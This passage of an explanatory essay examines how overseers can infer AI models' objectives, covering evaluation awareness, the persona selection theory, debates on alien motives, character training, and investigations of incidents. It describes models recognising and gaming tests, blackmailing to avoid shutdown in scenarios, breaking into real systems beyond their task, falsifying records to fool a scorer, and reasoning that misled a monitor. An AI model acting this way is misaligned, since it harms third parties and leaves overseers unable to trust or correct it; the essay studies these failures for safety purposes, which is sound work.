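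Alien errors don't necessarily reveal an objective either. A model that miscounts coffee mugs could be pursuing almost anything.

### What narrows the choice

People often agree when they judge each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. An overseer needs similar assumptions about models, and she can get some of them from evidence other than test results.

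A model's training is one source of such evidence. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who help with a report usually want it to be right and hardly anyone defeats their own purpose every time. This makes the mirror-image explanation very unlikely, though researchers dispute how far training on human writing justifies attributing human motives to a model. What we know about training can also be evidence that a model has not learned the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues expect models to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended objective or that bring rewards more often, and both kinds are common in complex tasks.

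In the coding model example, the starting odds determined how confident the company was after the 1,000 tests. If evidence about training had justified odds of 999 to 1, the company would have finished at 99.9% instead of 90%, and the whole difference would have come from that evidence. Langosco and colleagues describe the inference similarly, weighting how well each possible objective explains the behaviour by how likely that objective was beforehand. They acknowledge that useful starting probabilities are generally hard to define.

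An overseer can also change the situation, as the researchers did with the permeable wall. This works if the model is about as capable in the new situation as in the original, which she can check separately. If an agent learns to fetch coins from anywhere in a level after only a little extra training, it probably wasn't trying and failing to fetch them before.

Evidence about a model's internal workings can help when its actions are ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These motives are opposites, but she would calculate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the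 second. Someone who could inspect the calculation could tell which motive she had, provided they knew what each part of it stood for. Watching Alice play when she already knew Bob's cards would also help.

The CoinRun agent shows that internal evidence can also mislead. Its critic estimated how promising each situation was and guided the learning of the part that chose actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the presence of a coin did not discernibly change these estimates, which correctly suggested that the agent was not pursuing coins. But the estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, so anyone relying on them would have expected it to stop there. Instead, it ran through the wall.

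Companies can combine several kinds of evidence. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concerns models that might covertly undermine their developers' control. It lists four claims that a developer should be able to make, only one of which depends on tests: training did not reward such behaviour, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the developer would have detected any reasoning about it.

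### Models that recognize a test

A model's objective could also be to behave well whenever it seems to be under evaluation. A model with this objective would behave like one with the intended objective in every test it recognizes as a test, so good results in those tests can't show which objective it has, however varied the tests are.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of situations of a certain kind, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognized none of 100 tests of such situations, it would have almost no chance of passing them all. If it recognized 95 of them, only the other five would provide evidence about its behaviour outside tests, and it would pass all 100 about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

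Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize tests, has become common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the evaluation awareness of Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of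 American models.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise. An overseer needs to know how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, and there is less evidence about that. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

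One way to measure the effect is to run a task with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment, done in a couple of days, that gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. When an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

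Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its results in opposite directions. The models' guesses about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether they recognize that they are being tested.

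Even when newer models clearly behave better in a test, the reason may be uncertain. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about one such improvement, which could have come from better training or from greater awareness of evaluation. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated a model that often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

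An assessor can compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and repeat the most important tests with and without signs of evaluation. If the results differ, she knows that the model's behaviour depends on whether it detects a test. If they are the same, she still has to find out whether the model recognized both versions as tests.

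## Whether to reason about a model as one would about a person

Even when tests don't settle what a model's objective is, its overseer has to predict how it will behave. Suppose the owner of a customer-service model that has only answered questions now lets it issue refunds and asks it to raise customer satisfaction. The model learns that nobody checks refunds under $20, so it could raise its satisfaction score by giving refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them. If a new clerk were in that position, the overseer would use what she knew about his honesty in other matters to predict what he would do. Researchers disagree about whether she can do the same with a language model.

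### A character that training selects

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that one can often reason about a model as one would about a person. On their account, a language model first learns to predict how texts continue, in a stage called pre-training. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue it well, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. From a vast number of texts, it learns to produce many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems of science fiction. Developers then use post-training, such as rewarding helpful answers, to bring out and refine the Assistant, the character users mostly deal with.

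Marks and colleagues compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the author but sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do. If they are right, someone who knows the Assistant's traits can predict much of what the system will do in untested situations.

### How one bad trait spreads

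The theory's most distinctive predictions are about training. For any training example, a developer can ask what sort of character would give the response it contains, and should expect training on it to make the Assistant more like that character.

This would explain the emergent misalignment mentioned earlier. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Insecure code has no technical connection with world domination, but a person who slips security flaws into a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious. In a harmless example of the same effect, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

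Suppose, as an invented example, that the Assistant is either a conscientious programmer or a saboteur, with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the programmer, and that a saboteur is 25 times as likely to write insecure code unasked. One training example of such code changes the odds to 99 to 25, which raises the probability of a saboteur from 1% to 20%. A second changes them to 99 to 625, which raises it to 86%. If the user had requested insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would have written it, so the odds would have stayed the same.

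Experiments support that last step. When researchers added a request for insecure code to the same training examples, the model no longer became broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. They also warn that a model trained to answer "I don't know" when it is keeping something confidential may become more willing to lie in general, so developers should train it to say that it can't answer.

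Training probably does more than adjust odds of this kind. Marks and colleagues cite research in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch, and other studies that found a few internal features that appeared only after post-training.

### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the model

Some of the behavioural evidence comes from models talking as if they were human. One Claude model, put in charge of a vending machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors". Models also draw on characters that are not human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it named making paperclips as the goal, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find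 it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal.

Human-sounding remarks by a model are weak evidence about its motives, since it could pick up a turn of phrase from human writing without picking up anything else. Evidence from a model's internal activity is stronger. Wang and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow training, and found an internal feature that had become more active. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary texts. Strengthening it made the model behave worse and suppressing it made the model behave better, so the feature helped cause the behaviour.

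Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, with helpful human professionals close to the Assistant's end. The direction already existed before post-training, when there was no Assistant to represent, which suggests that post-training picks out a region of an existing range of characters. Marks and colleagues caution that, in all such findings, features that come from human writing may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, in which case any stranger ones would tend to go unnoticed.

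### Alien errors from a human-like character

The Assistant may be a human-like character and still miscount the letters in "strawberry", because the mistake could come from the model that produces the character's lines. Similarly, a character in a novel might say that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it, even if the character's intentions are ordinary. On this view, a model can have human-like intentions and still make errors that people rarely would.

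An overseer should therefore keep the two kinds of likeness apart, since neither absurd mistakes nor familiar ones reveal much about a model's motives.

An observer can put almost any strange output down to limited ability, which protects the theory from a good deal of contrary evidence. Marks and colleagues concede that it is often difficult to decide whether a behaviour supports their account. But they say text that serves a purpose other than portraying the character would count against it, much as a novelist might use the numbers in dialogue to send coded messages.

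### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their theory is. On one extreme view, the language model has goals of its own, plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them, and might one day stop. People who hold this view depict the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the model runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and only the Assistant has goals.

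An overseer could easily miss a possibility that lies between these. Suppose a model has learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to present an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets a false impression either way, but in the second case no character is being dishonest, and someone who judged the Assistant as she would a person would find nothing wrong with it.

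One experiment shows the Assistant's preferences appearing in the user's text. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks, a harmless probability problem for heads and a program for poisoning a city's water for tails. Asked to continue the message, the model wrote "heads" with a probability of 88% and "tails" with 1%. Across many versions of this test, it favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training was typically close to even. This rules out the idea that a post-trained model is purely a neutral predictor of text. But the experiment can't distinguish whether the preferences belong to the language model itself or the Assistant's traits carried over to the other characters.

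The theory may also become less accurate. Systems that learned chess and Go entirely by trial and error pursue their goals without any human character to draw on. More training of that kind may give language models goals that don't belong to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think it could happen.

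### Why Anthropic encourages human-like qualities

Anthropic trains Claude partly on the assumption that teaching it a narrow behavior changes its whole character. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the company's intended values and conduct for Claude in *Claude's Constitution*. They expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because it learned from human writing. They also write that encouraging some human-like qualities "may be actively desirable".

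Askell and colleagues prefer to cultivate Claude's judgement and explain the few firm rules, because a narrow lesson may generalize badly. Suppose Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't serve the person. Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave accordingly elsewhere. A more general reason for their approach is that people have long experience of predicting human-like minds and almost none of predicting any other kind.

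The document doesn't rely on a human-like character alone, though. Askell and colleagues put human oversight above Claude's other ethical commitments, because training is imperfect and any version of Claude could have harmful values. They want Claude not to undermine oversight even when it is confident that it knows better.

Developers may want a model to accept being switched off or having its values rewritten, which most people would resist. Marks and colleagues observe that few fictional characters are comfortable with either, or with having many copies of themselves, and they recommend adding characters who are to the training data. An overseer who assumed that a model would react to its own replacement as a person would might be predicting a reaction that its developers had tried to train out.

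### The argument that motives will be alien

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that human-sounding behaviour is a poor guide to what an AI wants. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written in November 2025 shortly before he joined Anthropic, sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a complicated tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
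2. The world that such an AI would most like would be worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could take over and reshape the world as it liked.
4. Building one by current methods would therefore end in a worthless world.

The main support for the first step is an analogy with evolution. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily. Once technology made Oreos and Doritos possible, the same taste led people to eat unhealthily. A small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large. Soares expects something similar to happen with AI, so he thinks a model's helpfulness today probably won't carry over to the future.

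The analogy describes a real process, since the game-playing agent that ran past the coin had also learned a drive that worked only while its surroundings stayed the same. But neither case shows how far a language model's motives will differ from the intended ones, or how likely a harmful difference is. The critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers parables and vague theoretical arguments instead of evidence.

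Carlsmith sees an important difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had the concept. During pre-training, a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are, so it already has those concepts when its developers begin to shape its motives. Carlsmith claims that this early understanding makes the model more likely to care about honesty, though it could still understand honesty without caring about it.

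He also accuses some pessimists of counting evidence selectively. If they count a chatbot's bizarre outburst as evidence that alignment is hard, they should also count the rarity of such outbursts as evidence that it is easier than they feared. When he wrote, models that had deceived people or resisted shutdown had mostly done so for recognizable reasons, such as finishing a task or protecting values they had learned in training. He had not seen a worrying case of a model pursuing a strange long-term goal of its own.

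The argument is about far more capable systems, so good behaviour today doesn't settle it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, judged most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Carlsmith himself thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would look alien if we understood them properly.

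### Whether alien motives can be safe

Carlsmith argues that strange motives in an AI need not lead to disaster. He accepts that an AI that reshaped the whole world to suit its long-term goals would need almost perfect goals, since a slight flaw, pursued to the limit, could ruin everything. But he doesn't think anyone should build such a system. He thinks the aim should be an AI that follows instructions and refuses rogue behavior, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Its motives can be imperfect or alien, as long as it refuses such behavior in the situations it actually meets.

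A system that optimizes for outcomes might tell one lie now to prevent five later. A person who simply won't lie judges the act itself, so she refuses even if this will lead her to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants AIs to treat instructions the way this person treats lying. Such an AI would accept an order to shut down, even though it could then obey no further orders, because it is following instructions now and not trying to maximize how much it obeys over its lifetime.

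He compares this with image classifiers, which recognize cats somewhat differently from people and misclassify specially altered pictures that would not fool a person. The classifiers can still be reliable enough for ordinary use, including on pictures unlike those in their training. Similarly, a model might refuse to lie out of "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Whether that is dangerous depends on what those cases are and whether the model will encounter them.

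The strongest objection to this argument concerns the model's other goals. Suppose honesty and schmonesty disagree about one plan in 1,000. A model that checks plans as they come up in routine work will seldom meet one of these exceptions. But a model that searches thousands of plans for the most profitable one its scruples allow may repeatedly choose an exception, because plans that an honest person would reject are often the most profitable. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and thinks it could affect even an AI with perfectly human scruples. The refund model would be more prone to this problem if its owner pushed it hard to raise its score.

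An AI may also have some interest in taking power and still not try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many drives will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI could always gain a little from more resources. Carlsmith replies that a small gain is not enough to motivate an attempt if the AI has a strong aversion to the act itself, would probably fail, or is content with what it can get legitimately. That reply is weaker for an AI powerful enough to take over easily, and he applies it mainly to systems of intermediate ability.

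Even then, safe behavior has to generalize. Developers can check that a model follows instructions when disobedience would do little harm, but they also need reason to think that it isn't faking and that it will behave the same way when disobedience could be catastrophic. Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make both harder to establish, because people can't easily predict how an unfamiliar concept will apply to a new case. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain AIs more intelligent than people, and hopes that developers would quickly stop doing so.

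### Building in human social drives

Language models have acquired human-like conduct by learning from what people wrote. Another approach would copy some of what makes people behave well. Steven Byrnes has proposed this for a hypothetical future AI that learns as the brain does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes the theory behind the proposal, in which one part of the brain learns from experience and a second, mostly hardwired part sets the goals and rewards that determine what the first learns.

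In Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, programmers would write rewards modelled on two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to have the good opinion of people one admires, and over time this develops into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or want to pick fights.

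He doesn't think sympathy would be enough. An AI that cared only about how people felt might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval is supposed to counteract this by making the AI want to respect people's preferences and social norms.

Byrnes discusses at length whether approval would keep working in an AI much more powerful than the people around it, but he isn't sure. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI might find the idea of getting caught absurd and lose that reason to be honest. But he also points out that people take pride in qualities nobody else will see, and that some hold themselves to the standards of a fictional character who can't catch them.

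Nobody has built such a system, so the proposal isn't evidence about the motives of current models. It does show that whether a system has human-like motives is a separate question from whether it behaves safely. People with unchecked power often behave badly. The persona theory has the same implication, since Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from familiar traits like ambition, paranoia and resentment. An overseer who was certain that a model had human-like motives would still need to find out which ones.

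### How far character training carries over

Anthropic's experiments test some of these ideas. Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. It measures how often the model took the unethical option in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

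| Extra training | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining in very similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Examples of advising users on their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Thousands of examples of the right action in situations nearly the same as the test made only a modest difference. Examples that included good reasons helped far more. Examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice also worked, although they were much less like the test. They needed about one twenty-eighth as much text to get a similar result as examples in which the model faced the dilemma itself.

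The persona theory would predict this. An AI that passes up a chance to commit blackmail might be principled, timid or focused on another task, while one that explains why blackmail is wrong is more clearly principled. Two other findings fit the theory. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the good character belonged partly to the name. In another experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, although the stories were not about blackmail.

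Kutasov and colleagues explain the original misbehaviour similarly. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of an AI acting on its own. They think that when the model faced a dramatic scenario, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in such stories.

The results also give Carlsmith some support, because good conduct carried over to situations quite unlike the training, whatever motives produced it. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument concerns situations that nobody can safely stage. Anthropic published these scenarios after the models' pre-training, so the models could not have read about them. But training in ethical reasoning might also make a model better at recognizing an ethical test.

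Other results suggest that a trained character can fail to carry over to situations unlike its training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Even Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked what it believed and what Claude believed, so it had not fully taken on the character Anthropic described.

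By December 2026, Jack Lindsey, one of the three people who had proposed the persona theory, sounded less confident about such training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and reported which worked best on a few kinds of dilemma, while Lindsey was describing a frequent outcome. Together, the two accounts suggest that character training can generalize broadly, but that nobody can assume it has done so in a given model.

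How well a good character survives further training is also uncertain. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the improvement lasted through later training by trial and error, but that training was also aimed at harmlessness. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a separate project from August 2026, did not test whether its improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks.

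### What to expect in an untested situation

The positions lead to different expectations about the refund model, and to different ways of checking them.

| Position | What the refund model will do | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Persona theory | What the character implied by its training would do. An honest clerk would report the gap | Whether training ever rewarded small deceptions, and whether the model is honest in unrelated tasks |
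| Yudkowsky and Soares | No firm prediction for a model of limited ability. Its good record will mean little once it is far more capable | Whether its conduct changes as its abilities and options grow |
| Carlsmith | Probably refuse, whatever its motives, if it has refused similar temptations | Whether it still refuses when the pressure to raise its score increases |
| Byrnes, for a future AI with human-like drives | Refuse out of sympathy or pride, unless only the thought of getting caught held it back | Whether it behaves the same when discovery is impossible |

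(The constitution sets out the conduct that Anthropic intends, which would be to leave the money alone, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude won't always live up to it.)

The persona theory is the most useful to an overseer because it connects behavior she can observe now with behavior she can't. If she finds that the model pads its expense reports, she has reason to worry about how it handles refunds. The theory works best for conversations and for office work that resembles what people do and write about. She should rely on it less for a model that has had long training on results alone, or that works with material no person handles, such as raw readings from thousands of industrial sensors. Marks and colleagues say their theory might fail in such settings.

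She can treat her human intuitions as predictions and test them. Before giving the model access to real refunds, she writes down what an honest clerk would do in a dozen invented cases, then runs the model on them. She repeats some under a different name, since the model's good character may depend on being called "Claude" or whatever the product is called. She also runs some cases as conversations and others with working tools, because Claude's original problems appeared when it could act. If the model behaves like the honest clerk in every version, she has better reason to expect the same in similar cases. If it gives others good advice but takes the money itself, she has learned that its statements about honesty don't predict its behavior.

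She could also ask a clerk why he did something. A model's written reasoning has often served the same purpose but is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers are trying to read the unwritten part directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal state in words and a second to reconstruct the state from the description. A description earned a reward only if it preserved information about the state. The method was used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

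## Deciding what a real failure shows

When an agent does real damage, people can usually find a human-sounding explanation, such as carelessness, over-eagerness or pressure to finish. The explanation matters because it determines the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive actions until a person approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring will get around the filter.

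### Three readings and the tests that separate them

Suppose an agent has broken into a system it had no permission to access. It may have had its facts wrong, for instance by believing the system was a dummy built for an exercise. It may have pursued its task too aggressively, with little regard for the damage. Or it may have had a different goal, such as escaping its monitors.

The record of the break-in could look the same under each reading. An investigator can learn more by repeating the run with one thing changed, because the readings predict different results.

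| Change in the rerun | Mistake about the facts | Excessive pursuit of the task | Different objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer facts | Stops | Carries on, or looks for another route | Carries on, unless the facts affect its own aim |
| Explicit prohibition | Stops | Stops for a while, or looks for a loophole | Stops where it expects someone to check |
| Permission to give up without penalty | Carries on, because it sees nothing wrong | Gives up | Carries on |

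Reruns can't prove what a model's objective is, but they can provide strong evidence against an interpretation that predicts the wrong result.

### What Anthropic's reruns found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic first thought the models had been mistaken about the facts, because they had regularly described the real internet as a simulation.

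Anthropic revised that explanation in September, after a longer investigation that also covered a fourth incident. Its researchers stopped the recorded runs at chosen points, edited what the model could see, and let it continue from there many times.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository and then entered a real company's database. The researchers reran the incident, adding signs that the systems were real just before the point where the model committed to this plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted because it mistakenly believed the target wasn't real, its behaviour should have changed along with what it wrote.

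Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, recognized it as real, and attacked it anyway. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company's website was reachable from within the exercise. More evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behavior, but evidence that the attack was unauthorized did.

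The third model, an internal research model, lost access to its assigned target when the machine shut down. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that this internet was a complete replica, and broke into an outsider's system.

| Change | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More signs that the target was real | No clear change in behaviour | Acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% | Not directly comparable |
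| Flat statement that it was real | Abandoned its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of reruns | Not needed, as it already knew | Stopped in 100% of reruns, compared with 5.5%, when the statement was put into its own reasoning |
| Explicit limit or prohibition | Stopped at once in 90% of reruns | Acted against the target in 0% | Also responded best to a recent reminder |
| Permission to give up without penalty | No result reported | No result reported | Gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target |

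The Opus 4.7 results are consistent with a careless mistake about what the model was permitted to do. In reruns of key moments, the model questioned whether it was authorized only 1.5% of the time. The research model seems to have been partly mistaken and partly unwilling to leave its task unfinished. When researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone but always began looking for simulated targets instead.

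Excessive pursuit of the task best explains Mythos 5's failure. A reminder stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read before acting, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic's researchers suspect a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction it has already seen.

They found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had tried to hide what it did or had a goal beyond the exercise, but they still judged the conduct misaligned and attributed it to recklessness and biased reasoning. In another of their tests, which bears on the filter described above, an automatic check used in one of the company's products would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a limited number of reruns, the model often tried to get around the block, but only by making fairly simple changes to its actions.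 It did not attack the check itself, which an agent determined to escape oversight might have done.

These reruns started partway through an incident, so each model had a history of harmful actions in its context and may have continued because of that. In many of the reruns, another Claude model also invented the outside systems' replies. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

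### How far to trust the model's own account

Anthropic based its first explanation on the models' written reasoning, and later said that it should not have relied on that reasoning alone to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. To see whether Mythos 5 could have recognized the real internet, the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

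The model's answers also depended on who might read them. When the researchers paused the run and asked about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, or 27% if they described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

This kind of reasoning is familiar because people also find reasons to finish what they have started. It can persuade a reviewer, and it persuaded an AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could see only the actions.

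Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The study by Young described earlier suggests that a reviewer who reads only the final answer may learn even less.

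An agent's admission should carry more weight than its excuse. Suppose an honestly mistaken agent would write "this is only a simulation" 90% of the time, and a reckless one looking for a justification would write it 60% of the time. That sentence would favour the honest mistake by only 1.5 to 1. If the mistaken agent would write "this is outside my task, but I'll continue" 1% of the time and the reckless one 20%, that sentence would favour recklessness by 20 to 1. These figures are invented, but a model has less reason to make a false admission than a false excuse.

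Evidence from inside the model may help when its words are in doubt. Anthropic's researchers applied the method described earlier, which turns a model's internal state into words, to Mythos 5. At 19% of the points where the model called its surroundings simulated, the description suggested that they were real. The researchers consider this only weak evidence, because the method can describe things that aren't there. They still trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than their other methods, because they have the most experience interpreting them.

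### Motives in the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had been working on a set of hacking tasks, many of which were impossible to solve in the permitted way. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried to establish why the agents joined the attack. It had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

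An AI analyst sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time by motive, and an agent could have several. It found that 97 hoped to learn about or gain access to the program that would score their work, and 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

The agents almost certainly did not think the attack was permitted. Many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and one continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Admissions like these are the more credible kind.

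However, the agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers. If they had known that the scorer made no such check, they could have submitted those answers and received full marks, and the attack would have lost its main purpose. Correct information about the scoring might therefore have prevented the attack on Hugging Face without making the agents any less willing to cheat.

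Excessive pursuit of the task explains much of what the agents did, but not why some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Some believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose, but others still had large budgets. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate might explain this behavior, which METR could not investigate. More generally, the agents were trying to get a passing score by any means, like the imaginary coding model that aimed to pass its checks. This objective came from the assigned task but differed from the one their developers intended.

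Unlike the Claude models, these agents tried to conceal things. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries, always as small tests. When agents explained why they wanted to tamper with their records, they always said it was to deceive the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people, but no agent tried to alert a human, and some wrote innocent-looking descriptions for harmful changes to other people's software.

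METR's account of motive is less certain than Anthropic's because METR didn't rerun the agents. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of them, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the agents would have behaved differently in other circumstances. METR depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, to read most of the material. Its summaries often adopted the agent's point of view, so they may be too charitable.

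The incident included something like a test of whether prohibitions work. The instructions told agents to use only one specified method and warned that they would fail if they used another. The agents used other methods anyway. However, when one agent asked the others whether it should email an outside researcher, and another objected, it dropped the idea. One case is weak evidence, but it resembles the effect of a recent reminder on Mythos 5.

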